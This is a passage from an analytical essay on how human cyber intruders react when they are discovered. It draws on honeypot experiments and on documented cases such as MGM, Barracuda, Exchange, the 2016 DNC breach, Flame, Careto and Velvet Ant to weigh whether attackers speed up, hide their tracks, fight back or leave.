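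Intruders often check whether anyone else is logged in. In the Chinese trial, about 40% of those who typed anything began with a command that shows this. A program can make the same check and leave if it finds an administrator, so no person needs to be at the keyboard. In that case, someone had decided by the time the program was written that a machine with an active administrator was not worth keeping.

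Leaving is the best choice for an intruder who has barely started, because an administrator can throw them out within minutes, the machine holds little of value, and there are plenty of others. Suspecting a trap may have a similar effect. In *Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Duong and Custy proposed making ordinary computers look like honeypots to scare off intruders, who dislike having their methods recorded. They tested the idea on real attackers by making a honeypot more and more obvious, and attacks on it decreased.

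### The intruder who tried to delete everything

Only one intruder in these studies clearly tried to destroy a whole system, and nobody had told that intruder they had been detected. In *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021) set out to attract human intruders rather than automated programs. They protected three honeypots with strong passwords, blocked addresses after too many password guesses, and leaked the correct passwords on websites where hackers would find them. Two of the honeypots sometimes refused a command or answered it with an insult. The researchers recorded more than 200 sessions.

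One intruder, probably the same person throughout, came back for nine sessions. In the first two, the intruder tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, which would not run. The intruder then tried to gain administrator rights and update the system, but both attempts failed. Next, the intruder entered a command to delete every file on the machine, which also failed because the honeypot only imitated a computer. The intruder went straight back to installing software, and in one session tried to set up a firewall to keep everyone else out.

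The attempted deletion was probably not a calculated exit, because if it had worked, the intruder would have lost a machine they evidently still wanted. Frustration is a better explanation, though the intruder may also have hoped to remove whatever was blocking them. Most visitors who met refusals or insults just retyped the same command. This single case shows only that a blocked intruder may become destructive without any sign that they have been detected. Investigators should be careful about treating destruction as proof that an intruder knew they had been noticed.

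### From bare machines to organised groups

The trials provide very little evidence about early strikes, because the intruders had no later attack to launch ahead of schedule. Sobesto (2015), in *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior*, found that intruders on the Maryland honeypots mainly installed tools for controlling the machine as part of a network of hijacked computers. Installing such tools takes seconds or minutes, but a ransomware crew needs far longer to prepare its attack, and being discovered in that time might make it hurry. The absence of early strikes on honeypots is therefore no evidence that such a crew would wait.

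The warnings also had no consequences. Intruders who ignored them kept their access, usually for the full 30 days, and could learn that nothing would happen. The messages hardly reduced the chance that the access would still work the next day, so the timing model predicts little reaction. A company that has found an intruder starts closing accounts and disconnecting machines, and a group that reads the company's internal messages, as Scattered Spider has done, knows that more of this is coming. Such a group should react more strongly than any intruder in these trials, but the trials can't show whether it would strike, hide or leave.

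The administrator result probably carries over best, at least to intruders who have only just got in. An organised criminal group with many possible victims has the same reason as a lone hacker to drop one that is watching closely. That reason weakens as the group puts more work into a victim, and in none of the honeypot trials here did an intruder have weeks of work to lose.

Intruders used at least one of the track-covering commands on 57% of the computers that gave no sign of surveillance. Organised groups probably clean up at least as often, because they have more to hide and better tools. So an investigator who finds deleted logs after a real intrusion can't conclude from the deletion alone that the intruders knew they had been noticed.

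## Do intruders speed up when they fear discovery?

Unlike the honeypot visitors, a ransomware crew halfway through its preparations has an attack it can bring forward. Security companies often say that intruders hurry because they fear discovery, but this can mean two things. An individual intruder may speed up after seeing a sign that the defenders have noticed it, or criminals in general may work faster than they used to because companies have become better at spotting them. The two claims need separate evidence, since a gang that encrypts every victim within a day, whether or not it has been noticed, is not reacting to signs of discovery.

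To show that a particular intruder sped up, an investigator needs to know its earlier pace, when it learned that the defenders had noticed it, and what it did next. At least some of this information is available for three large attacks.

### MGM Resorts, 2023

The ransomware gang ALPHV attacked the casino company MGM Resorts in September 2023, reportedly costing it more than $100 million (Higgins, 2023). A few days later the gang published its own account, which the blogger Dissent (2023) reprinted in full in *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting*.

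By this account, the gang had been inside the network since Friday, 8 September. It was collecting passwords from servers that connected MGM to Okta, the service that managed its logins. MGM found out, shut those servers down and on Sunday night blocked all access to its Okta system. The gang insists that it had not yet deployed any ransomware when MGM's staff began taking systems offline. It says it tried to contact MGM, failed, waited a day and on Monday encrypted more than 100 hypervisors. By then MGM had brought in outside firms to help contain the attack.

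The gang's order of events is more credible than the motives it gave. It had good reasons to tell the story this way, because it was still trying to get paid and this version blamed MGM's staff for breaking the company's systems and its managers for bringing on the encryption by refusing to talk. The gang also threatened further attacks, so it wanted MGM to believe it still had access. But MGM and its outside responders could check the sequence against their logs, and the gang gained little by admitting that MGM had spotted it within days.

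Even taken at face value, the account describes a fairly patient gang. The gang claims it kept the highest administrator rights in Okta and in MGM's Microsoft cloud while MGM was trying to evict it. It never mentions a fear of losing access, only that MGM would not answer. In the timing model, a thief with several ways in can wait, as this gang did. A gang that expected to lose all its access would probably have encrypted on Sunday night. The arrival of the outside firms may have changed the gang's mind, but it doesn't say so.

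We also can't tell when the gang would have encrypted if nobody had noticed it. Monday was the fourth day of the intrusion. In the ransomware attacks that the security company Secureworks surveyed that year, two-thirds of gangs launched the ransomware within a day, as Higgins reports. ALPHV was slower than most, but it may have planned to encrypt on Monday all along. The same uncertainty applies to the attack on the British Library the following month, which came two days after a security manager had blocked suspicious activity. The MGM attack is decent evidence that a gang will encrypt even when defenders are watching, but weak evidence that discovery made it act sooner.

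### Barracuda, 2023

The evidence of a reaction is much better for UNC4841, a group of spies that exploited a flaw in Barracuda's Email Security Gateway, a device that filters a company's email. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) investigated the campaign for Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, after Barracuda asked for help. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*, they trace it back to October 2022 and say with high confidence that the group was working for China.

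UNC4841 sent its victims emails with an archive file attached. One of the file names inside the archive contained a command, which the device ran while scanning the attachment. The group probably made the emails look like clumsy spam, some with placeholder text still in them, so that nobody would look at them closely. It then installed backdoors, hidden programs that let it return, and collected email from the victims that interested it.

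This went on for more than seven months before Barracuda discovered the group on about 19 May 2023. Barracuda patched the flaw the next day and sent out a script to remove the intruders on 21 May. The group changed its methods that same day, according to TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*. By 22 May it had altered two of its main backdoors to defeat the fix, and over the next two days it worked quickly against victims in at least 16 countries. Barracuda did not announce the flaw publicly until 23 May, so the group probably learned it had been discovered from the fixes arriving on the devices it was using.

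A second surge followed in early June, after Barracuda had told customers to replace the affected devices. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* quotes Mandiant as calling this the most intense activity of the campaign. The group installed new backdoors, but only on selected victims' devices. The Skipjack backdoor was installed on about 5.8% of the compromised devices, mostly at governments and technology companies, and Depthcharge on about 2.6%. Mandiant concluded that the group had these tools ready in case somebody exposed the campaign, according to TechTarget.

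The link between discovery and reaction is hard to dispute. The group had operated for seven months, then reacted within a day or so of discovery and rewrote its programs specifically to survive Barracuda's removal script. The size of the surges is less certain. Mandiant and Barracuda were watching the devices far more closely after 19 May, so some of the extra activity they recorded may be activity they would previously have missed, though this wouldn't explain the rewritten programs.

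The group sped up its efforts to keep its access to existing victims, and increasingly to only the most valuable of them. Mandiant and Barracuda found no newly compromised devices after the patch of 20 May. The group also tried to move from the email devices deeper into its victims' networks, but TechTarget dates the first sign of this to 16 May, before Barracuda had noticed anything. Mandiant doesn't say whether the group also stole data faster. The group did not turn to destruction, unlike the attackers who tried to spread ransomware after Sophos had begun fixing its firewalls in 2020.

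This behaviour fits poorly with the timing model's prediction that a spy who has been noticed should leave or go quiet. But Barracuda was about to expose the campaign whatever UNC4841 did, so a quiet exit would have done little to protect the group's tools or spare its government embarrassment. The spare backdoors also gave the group a fair chance of keeping access to its most valuable victims. A spy who has already lost secrecy and has prepared for eviction has good reason to stay and fight to keep its access. The invented numbers for the spy in the earlier table don't reflect either condition.

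### Microsoft Exchange, 2021

An intruder can also lose access to a network when a software maker fixes the flaw it depends on, even if nobody there has noticed the intruder. This happened on a huge scale with Exchange, the Microsoft program that runs many organisations' email. Four flaws, used together, let an attacker without a password take over any Exchange server it could reach. A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Hafnium had been using them quietly. The dates below come mainly from KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a security news site, and the security company ESET (2021).

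| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Earliest known attacks |
| 5 January | A researcher at the Taiwanese company DEVCORE alerts Microsoft |
| 18 February | Microsoft plans to release a patch on 9 March |
| 23 February | Microsoft sends sample attack code to about 80 security partners |
| 26–27 February | Targeted attacks turn into mass scanning of the internet |
| 28 February – 2 March | At least five more groups start using the flaws |
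| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patch, a week early |
| 3 March | Attackers take over thousands more servers every hour |

The attackers suddenly sped up in late February, before the patch was released. Ryan Kalember of the email security company Proofpoint said it looked almost as if they knew their opportunity was about to end (The Japan Times, 2021). It is uncertain how they might have known. Microsoft told DEVCORE on 27 February that the patch was nearly ready, according to Unit 42, but the mass scanning had started the day before. A leak of the sample attack code is a more likely explanation. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* describes an inquiry into whether one of the partners had leaked the code, since some of the tools in the second wave resembled it.

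If the attack code leaked, the groups that joined from 28 February may have had it for only a few days. In that case they had no slower pace to speed up from, and the rush would not show that they feared discovery. Hafnium had been working more slowly before then, and it probably joined the rush too, since an FBI official has blamed it for breaking into more than 12,700 US organisations, which would be hard to do while staying discreet throughout.

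The US case against Xu Zewei, an alleged member whom Italy extradited in April 2026, offers the best chance of learning what the group's members were thinking. According to the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu reported his successful intrusions to a Chinese intelligence officer on about 28 February 2021, and the officer then told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a colleague. Someone was evidently tracking successful intrusions at the height of the rush, but prosecutors describe no order to hurry and no warning about the patch.

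The second surge, after 2 March, has a competing explanation. Attackers can study a patch to find out what it fixes, then build their own attack against anyone who has not installed it. ESET could rule this out for the groups that struck before the patch, but not for one that started a few hours afterwards and went after about 650 servers in three days. Attackers were hurrying to get in before their victims installed the patch, but many may have been able to attack only because they could study it.

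In both surges the attackers mostly planted web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. A web shell keeps working after the victim installs the patch, so attackers who plant one in time may keep their access for months. The group that targeted 650 servers later installed more advanced tools on only a few of them. Victims included schools, hospitals and regional hotel chains, which are unlikely targets for an intelligence service with time to choose. The timing model predicts that attackers will become less selective in this way when persistence falls sharply.

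The haste made the campaign much broader and left thousands of servers open to other intruders. ESET suspects that one criminal group, which mined cryptocurrency on victims' servers, got in through web shells that other attackers had left. By 12 March, Microsoft was warning of attempts to install ransomware on the affected servers. At the end of the month, hundreds of web shells remained on US servers, and the Justice Department had to get a court's permission to remove them itself.

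### Why did ransomware get faster?

The claim that cybercriminals in general have sped up rests largely on figures from Secureworks. In the ransomware cases it worked on, the median time from first access to encryption fell from 5.5 days to 4.5 days and then, in Secureworks' *2023 State of the Threat Report* (2023), to less than one day. In about a tenth of cases it was under five hours. Secureworks calls this dwell time, although it measures the time until the ransomware runs, whether or not anyone has detected the intruder by then.

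Don Smith, then the company's vice-president of threat intelligence, said the likely cause was the criminals' "desire for a lower chance of detection", according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can go from click to compromise in less than a day*. He said security companies had become much better at recognising the early stages of an attack, so gangs had turned to simpler and quicker operations instead of encrypting a large company across all its sites.

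This theory is reasonable, because an intruder that always expects to be caught soon should settle for a smaller gain, much like one that has just seen a sign of discovery. But it also flatters a company that sells detection, and Smith's remarks contain no direct evidence of what the gangs were thinking. Small, quick attacks would also become more common if a different kind of criminal had entered the business. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware dwell times now measured in hours, says Secureworks* describes several new groups, including MalasLocker, which named 171 victims after exploiting vulnerable Zimbra servers. Taking over one exposed server is quicker than taking over a whole company, whether or not the attacker fears discovery.

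The spread of the times supports the idea of two kinds of attack. Two-thirds took less than a day and a fifth took more than a week, leaving only about 13% in between. With so few in the middle, the median can drop from several days to several hours when quick attacks grow from just under half of the total to just over half, without a typical gang becoming five times faster.

Better detection could also lower the median without any gang changing its behaviour. Slow attacks give defenders more time to intervene, so if defenders improve, a larger share of the attacks that succeed will be quick ones. This effect would have to be very large to explain the whole drop. With a median of 4.5 days, fewer than half of the attacks in the 2022 figures can have taken less than a day. Suppose it was 45 in every 100. For those 45 to make up two-thirds of all successful attacks, defenders would have to stop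 another 33 or so of the 55 slower ones, and the number of successful attacks would fall by about a third. Instead, the gangs named 600 victims on their websites in May 2023, three times the 2022 figure. Those sites are an imperfect count, because gangs typically use them to press victims who haven't paid. Still, for the number of victims to triple while defenders stopped that many more attacks, the number of attempts would have had to more than quadruple.

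Automation is a more convincing alternative explanation. *From weeks to hours*, by ThreatDown, another company that sells monitoring, lists both fear of detection and ready-made ransomware kits as reasons for the speed-up. The kits now include scripts that do much of the network mapping and password collection criminals used to do by hand, so a gang with such a kit will finish sooner even if it has no fear of detection.

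ThreatDown's two example cases, both from June 2024, don't settle whether fear of discovery makes intruders speed up. In one, the intruder started at about 1:30 a.m., was switching off the victim's security software an hour later, and had encrypted everything by 9 a.m. Disabling the software gave the intruder less reason to hurry, but it still moved quickly. In the other, the intruder was active by 9 a.m. and started encrypting at 4:50 the next morning. ThreatDown notes that attackers like to strike when IT staff are asleep. If that is why this attack took 19 hours, the intruder slowed down to avoid being noticed.

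The third explanation is division of labour. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access on to others, who carry out the ransomware attack. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant's explanation is that the specialists used to sell access on underground markets, but now increasingly work directly with a partner and install the partner's preferred tools during the break-in. This explanation doesn't involve fear of discovery. Such arrangements might also reduce the risk that defenders discover the access before it is sold, but bypassing the market makes business sense even without that benefit.

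The 22-second median measures how soon the second group has access, not how fast it attacks. Mandiant notes that the group can then act on its own timeline. As with Secureworks' figures, a median can also fall this far because the mix of hand-offs has changed. Once more than half are arranged in advance, the median will be close to zero even if the others still take days.

Fear of detection, automation and division of labour have probably all made intruders faster. They are hard to separate because a gang that wants to avoid detection will also want faster tools and partners who supply ready-made access. It would help to compare how fast gangs move in companies with good monitoring and in those with little. They should move faster in the well-monitored companies if fear is the main cause, and at about the same speed in both if the cause is better tools and ready-made access.

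### Do all intruders now move faster?

Outside ransomware, dwell time has recently risen. Across all the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the median time from intrusion to detection rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, while the share that victims discovered themselves rose from 43% to 52%. If better detection generally made intruders hurry, or just caught them sooner, the median should have fallen.

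Much of the rise comes from a change in who the intruders were. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant also handled many cases of North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The median dwell time was 122 days in espionage cases and the same in cases involving these workers. The overall median could therefore rise even if financially motivated intruders were as fast as before, or faster.

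Even among ransomware cases, what dwell time measures depends on who revealed the intrusion. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim, usually to demand payment, so dwell time reflects how fast they chose to work. In the other 56%, the victim or an outsider found the intrusion, so dwell time depends partly on how alert they were.

The figures for spies suggest that they respond to better detection by hiding better rather than speeding up. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes groups that deliberately install themselves on routers and other network devices, where ordinary security software doesn't run. Intrusions using Brickstorm, a backdoor for such devices, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder they can no longer tell how it got in. Better detection may push a thief, who needs only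 brief access, to finish within hours, but a spy gains from every further day of access and so has a reason to become harder to detect.

Some thieves still take their time, too. The DFIR Report's *Cat's Got Your Files* reconstructs an attack from March 2025 in which the intruder arrived with working passwords, including an administrator's, and within ten minutes reached one of the servers that control the whole network. It could probably have started encrypting that day. Instead it created some extra accounts, went away for several days, came back to copy files, and left again. On the ninth day, about 178 hours after it first logged in, it deleted the backup jobs and ran the ransomware. It did little to hide apart from giving its new accounts names that resembled real ones. The report describes no attempt by the victim to stop it during those nine days, so it apparently had no reason to rush.

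## Do intruders who are noticed hide their tracks, and do they leave for good?

The thief in that nine-day attack hardly bothered to hide, since the ransom note would reveal the break-in anyway. A spy wants nobody ever to find out, so under the timing model, a spy who knows the defenders have noticed should clean up carefully and leave. Spies do tend to clean up, but several of the best-documented ones fought to stay or came back later.

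### What an intruder leaves behind

An intrusion leaves evidence in several places. Operating systems and programs keep logs of logins, commands and errors. The intruder's tools sit on the disk, often next to files it has packed up to steal. A machine's working memory holds running programs and their data, including stolen passwords, until the machine restarts. Firewalls record which machines connected to which outside addresses. An intruder with administrator's rights can delete most of what is on a machine it controls, but not the log copies the machine has already sent to a separate server.

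Defenders need this evidence to find out how the intruder got in, so that they can close that route and warn others exposed to the same flaw. They also need to know how far the intruder spread, because otherwise they must either rebuild machines that may be clean or risk leaving compromised ones in use. If logs are missing, defenders can also overlook a foothold that lets the intruder back in after everyone thinks the eviction is over.

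In July 2020, the security company Volexity was investigating a break-in at a US think tank and suspected a server running Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. According to Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), the company could not work out exactly how the intruders had got in, so it could not report the circumstances to SolarWinds. In December, another security company, FireEye, revealed that the intruders had hidden a backdoor in one of Orion's updates. The same intruders had been breaking into US government agencies and private companies since at least March, according to CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency. If Volexity had found the entry point in July, other victims might have had about five months' more warning.

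The intruders, whom Volexity calls Dark Halo, had wiped logs and removed traces of their commands. They were also lucky that somebody had restarted the affected machines several times before Volexity arrived, which destroyed much of the evidence in memory. Volexity doesn't say which loss mattered more.

Whenever Dark Halo had exported a mailbox, it deleted the record of the export request. Because these deletions were routine, they are weak evidence of whether the intruders thought anyone was watching them. Similarly, researchers could infer little about fear from the many deletions on honeypots that showed no sign of surveillance.

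### How hiding can give an intruder away

Deleting evidence can alert defenders. When someone clears the Windows security log, Windows adds an entry recording that it was cleared. If a machine normally sends its logs to a central server every few seconds, defenders can see when it stops. Fire Ant, a group of spies that targets hypervisors, switched off the logging program on the machines it took over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prolonged Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign Targets VMware Appliances* reports that Sygnia, the security company that investigated, now tells defenders to treat an unexpected stop of that program as a warning sign.

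An attempt to hide also exposed Careto, a spying operation that had run since at least 2007. Its malware tried to evade antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky by exploiting a flaw that the company had fixed five years earlier. The company noticed the attempts and started to investigate, according to Kaspersky's *The Careto/Mask APT*.

Some intruders seem aware of this risk. Velvet Ant, another group that Sygnia investigated, tampered with the security software on newer workstations before installing its main tool. When it failed to disable the software on one workstation, it left that machine without installing anything.

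Mass deletion is a poor choice for intruders nobody has noticed, because it may draw attention to them. Once defenders notice them, the intruders have less secrecy to lose, and deletion may still protect their other footholds or the identities of the people involved. We should therefore expect intruders who had been more careful to delete their traces hurriedly and on a large scale after they are discovered.

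### The Democratic Party, 2016

The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018) gives an unusually detailed account of what one group of spies did when it learned that investigators were after it. It accuses eleven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, of conspiring to break into the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC) during the US presidential campaign. The allegations include exact dates and even the officers' web searches, but no court has tested them at a trial.

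| Date in 2016 | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| 12 April | The officers enter the DCCC's network with an employee's stolen password |
| 18 April | They enter the DNC's network through the DCCC's |
| May | Both organisations learn of the intrusions and hire a security firm |
| 13 May | The officers clear the event logs on a DNC computer |
| 25 May – 1 June | They steal thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server |
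| 31 May | One of them searches for the security firm and its reports on the group's tools |
| 1 June | They try to delete traces of their presence at the DCCC |
| 14 June | The DNC announces the hack |
| 15 June | The officers publish a blog post as "Guccifer 2.0" |
| 20 June | They spend over seven hours trying to reconnect to the DCCC, and delete logs on their own control server |
| September | They copy DNC data from a cloud-computing service |

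The search of 31 May is very good evidence that the officers knew about the investigation. Ivan Yermakov looked up the firm that the victims had hired and what it had published about X-Agent and X-Tunnel, the programs the group was using to watch employees and steal documents. Prosecutors don't say how he learned of the firm, but the group had been recording employees' keystrokes and screens for weeks and was by then taking the DNC's email, so it had plenty of chances to find out.

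The officers tried to clean up the next day with CCleaner, a program many people have at home to delete unwanted files. This was a rather crude choice for a military intelligence agency, and it may suggest haste. The log-clearing of 13 May is harder to interpret. The victims learned of the hack around then, but the officers may not have known this yet, and spies clear logs even when they don't think they have been noticed.

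The spies may have stolen the emails because they expected to lose their access, but there is no proof of this, since the theft began six days before the first clear sign that they knew of the investigation. The release of stolen documents was not a reaction to discovery, because the group had registered the website dcleaks.com on 19 April, the day after it entered the DNC's network. It started publishing on 8 June, before the DNC had announced anything.

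The announcement did change the group's cover story. On the afternoon of 15 June, somebody logged into a GRU server in Moscow and searched for English phrases such as "worldwide known" and "company's competence". About two hours later, a blog post containing those phrases appeared under the name Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. The post ridiculed the security firm and denied that any government was involved. The firm had publicly blamed Russia, so deleting evidence was no longer enough and the officers added false evidence.

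The logs that the group deleted on 20 June were on its own server and included the login history. Deleting them could make the officers harder to identify personally, but it could not help them keep their access to the Democrats' networks. The deletion evidently didn't hide their identities, as prosecutors later named several officers who had used the server and described what they had done there.

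The defenders' eviction of the intruders was incomplete, but accounts differ on how incomplete. Prosecutors say a Linux version of the X-Agent program remained on the DNC's network until October. According to Dark Reading's *Mueller Probe Yields Hacking Indictments for 12 Russian Military Officers*, a DNC spokesperson replied that the defenders had quarantined it in June and had no information that it had communicated with the GRU since then. Both statements can be true if the program was still there but cut off from its operators.

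The September theft is a clearer failure because it came three months after the DNC had publicly announced the hack. The officers got into DNC computers hosted by a cloud provider, copied them with the provider's backup function, and moved the copies to accounts they had registered with the same provider.

### Flame and Careto shut down

The clearest withdrawals happened after researchers publicly exposed an entire operation. Flame was a large set of spying tools that infected computers mainly in the Middle East. On 28 May 2012, Kaspersky and a Hungarian laboratory announced that they had discovered it. A few hours later, the servers that controlled it, which had run for years, stopped working normally, according to Kaspersky's *The Roof Is on Fire* (2012).

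In the following days, the operators used some of the remaining servers to send infected computers an uninstaller, which deleted Flame's files and then overwrote the disk with random characters so that nobody could recover them. The security company Symantec called it an "urgent suicide" command. The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012) explains that Symantec caught it on honeypots, because the owner of an ordinary computer would not have noticed anything. In Engadget's *Flame malware extinguishes itself, Microsoft protects against future burns* (2012), a Symantec manager says the attackers were trying to cover their tracks in any way they could.

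The operators had prepared for this. They built the uninstaller about three weeks before the public heard of Flame, according to ITPro's *Symantec puts Flame virus on suicide watch*, and Flame already contained a similar component called SUICIDE. The operators may have learned of the investigation in early May, or they may have been updating their removal tools routinely.

The operators tried to wipe two control servers, but investigators later found four programmers' nicknames on them, according to Kaspersky's *Coders Behind the Flame Malware Left Incriminating Clues on Control Servers*. The servers also contained traces of three related malicious programs, and Kaspersky's *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs* reports that at least one of them was still in use.

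Flame itself may not have been shut down completely. Kaspersky redirected 28 of Flame's domains to its own server, with help from the companies that ran the internet's address records, so that infected computers contacted Kaspersky instead of the spies. Meanwhile, the version of Flame changed on three of those computers, in Lebanon, Iraq and Iran. Either the operators still had undiscovered control servers, or Flame had some other way of updating itself.

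Careto's operators also shut down quickly. Kaspersky had counted more than 380 victims in 31 countries, including embassies, energy companies and activists. Kaspersky says the operators began taking their servers offline in January 2014, while the investigation was still under way. Its chief executive tweeted that the operation had closed four hours after the company's first public post about it, according to *Hunt on for attackers after Kaspersky unmasks major APT campaign* (2014). Both accounts can be true if the operators closed some servers during the investigation and the rest after the post. The operators also overwrote their log files instead of just deleting them, which made the logs harder to recover.

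For the next ten years, Kaspersky published nothing new about the group because it could find no trace of the group's activity. Then it identified attacks from 2019, 2022 and early 2024 that it attributes to Careto with medium to high confidence, mainly because the file names and methods resembled the old ones. Kaspersky's *Careto is back* reports that one Latin American organisation was a victim in the original campaign and again in 2019 and 2022. Kaspersky could not tell how the intruders got in in 2022.

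So the group was out of sight for about five years at most. It is unclear whether it was inactive or had just become better at hiding. *Mysterious hacking group Careto was run by the Spanish government, sources say* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) cites former Kaspersky employees and others who said Spain's government was behind the group. If they are right, its return isn't surprising, because a state still needs intelligence after losing one set of tools.

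Both groups behaved much as the timing model predicts for spies. Once antivirus companies know what a tool looks like, they can remove it from every customer's computer within days, so access to hundreds of victims loses its value at about the same time. An operator who stays after that gains little and gives researchers more to study.

### Spies who stayed to fight

Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in 2017 that intruders normally fled when defenders found them, but the intruders in one government network had not. Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017) quotes him as calling the incident "basically hand-to-hand combat within a network" and a first.

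The fight took place on the State Department's unclassified email system in November 2014 and lasted about 24 hours. (Ledgett first said late 2015, but the NSA confirmed to Nextgov that this was a mistake, according to *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017).) Whenever the NSA cut the connection between the intruders' server and their malware, the Russians set up a new one, according to officials quoted in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. The department had to shut down its email for several days.

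The intruders had good reason to make the effort, because access to the State Department could help them reach other networks. Unnamed officials said the same hackers had used that access to get into a White House network (Hackett, 2015, *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system*).

Dark Halo was less confrontational but just as persistent. Volexity first found it at the think tank in late 2019, while investigating a different, less skilled group. Dark Halo had been there undetected for several years and was returning several times a week to copy the email of particular executives, policy experts and IT staff. Volexity removed it, but Zetter writes in *Inside Everywhere All the Time* that it was soon back and had planted a backdoor. Volexity counted three separate incidents. In the second, the intruders exploited a flaw in the think tank's Exchange email server, and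 in the third they got in through SolarWinds.

During the second incident, the intruders read a mailbox that should have required a second login factor. They had taken a secret key from the mail server, which let them forge proof that the second check had already taken place. They also needed the user's password, but changing it would not have fixed the problem because the key would still have worked. Volexity therefore advises victims to replace all such keys after a breach. It also warns against new passwords that resemble the old ones, such as "Summer2020!" after "Spring2020!".

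Dark Halo was reading the email of the think tank's IT staff, who would discuss a break-in but not foreign policy. It seems likely that the group wanted to find out what the defenders knew, although Volexity doesn't say so.

### Why one eviction is often not enough

The most detailed account of an intruder surviving several evictions is Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence*. Velvet Ant had been inside a large organisation for about three years when Sygnia began work in late 2023. Sygnia identified and removed its tools and set up alerts to catch any attempt to return, but none went off.

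The group was still there. It had left copies of PlugX, a remote-control program popular with Chinese spies, on old servers running Windows Server 2003. These servers lacked the victim's security software and kept few logs. The copies had lain dormant for months, and the group now started using them. Sygnia had to reconstruct what the group was doing from the servers' memory.

The second eviction was much more thorough. The defenders wiped and reinstalled dozens of machines, retired many of the old servers and blocked hundreds of addresses and file signatures. Within days, PlugX was spreading again. This time the intruders controlled it through a file server inside the victim's network, so its communications looked like ordinary internal traffic.

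Sygnia watched the file server and found that a load balancer, a device that distributes traffic between servers, was sending it commands. Nobody had checked the load balancer because it wasn't supposed to be in use. A team had started installing it for a disaster-recovery project and never finished. It was connected to the internet outside the main corporate firewall, so the group could still reach it from an address that the defenders had blocked everywhere else. Sygnia couldn't find out how the group had first got in because the records on the device were poor.

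Sygnia did eventually evict the group, but the first attempt shows that a lack of alerts is much weaker evidence of success when intruders can wait. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose defenders think there is a 50% chance that they have missed a foothold. Suppose also that half of all intruders with a surviving foothold would lie low for a month, and that monitoring would catch 90% of the others. A month without alerts would then reduce the chance of a missed foothold to about 35%, compared with 9% if intruders never lay low.

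Fire Ant broke back into machines while the defenders were still cleaning them, then switched to different tools and renamed its programs. Some of the new names imitated the forensic tools responders were using, according to The Hacker News' *ESXi Hosts and vCenter Environments* (2025). A responder who saw such a program running might assume that a colleague had started it. The group resembles UNC3886, the spies who replaced their exposed addresses within a week, according to The Record's *Stealthy cyber spies linked to China compromising virtualization software globally*.

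### Microsoft and Midnight Blizzard

A spy that has lost its original access can also carry on from outside. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered that a Russian group it calls Midnight Blizzard was reading some of its employees' email. *Microsoft says Russian state-sponsored hackers gained access* reports that the group had first looked for information about itself. It seems to have wanted to find out how much Microsoft knew about it, like the hackers who allegedly searched a judge's email for "scattered spider".

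Microsoft announced the intrusion a week later. Microsoft (2024) reports that in February the group increased some of its attacks, including password sprays, as much as tenfold over January's already large volume. A password spray tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The group also used information from the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems.

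The tenfold figure is the upper end for "some aspects" of the attack, and it counts attempts, most of which presumably failed. Microsoft was also watching the group more closely by then, which may explain some of the increase, though a company that already logs failed logins is unlikely to have missed nine-tenths of them in January.

Discovery probably made the group hurry. The stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that Microsoft and its customers had sent each other. Microsoft was going through the same emails and warning the customers, so each secret would stop working as soon as its owner replaced it. In the timing model's terms, the secrets had low persistence, which is a reason to try them quickly. Microsoft doesn't offer this explanation, and the explanation wouldn't account for the password sprays, which rely on guessing. The group may have increased those because it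 no longer had a reason to avoid notice.

Most of the evidence for spies who stay and resist removal may come from one Russian service and a few Chinese groups, so these cases are less independent than they look. US officials attribute the SolarWinds campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft calls the group behind it Midnight Blizzard, and researchers generally blame the same group for the State Department break-in. Sygnia investigated both Velvet Ant and Fire Ant, and links both to China.

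Published accounts are also biased toward intruders who fight back for weeks, because a security company has almost nothing to write about when an intruder deletes its tools and disappears. Ledgett, who had seen many intrusions, thought that fleeing was normal, at least until 2014. He gave no figures, but his impression helps correct for this bias.

### Thieves who announce their retirement

Criminals sometimes announce that they are leaving. In September 2025, hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted a farewell message on behalf of more than a dozen criminal groups, including Scattered Spider. They said they had achieved their aims and would now go silent. They added that their names might still come up when companies disclosed earlier break-ins, but that this would not mean they were active again.

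A few days later, British police arrested Thalha Jubair and rearrested Owen Flowers for the attack on Transport for London. In early October, about three weeks after the farewell, hackers using the name Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters threatened on a new website to publish data from about 40 companies that used the business software Salesforce unless somebody paid.

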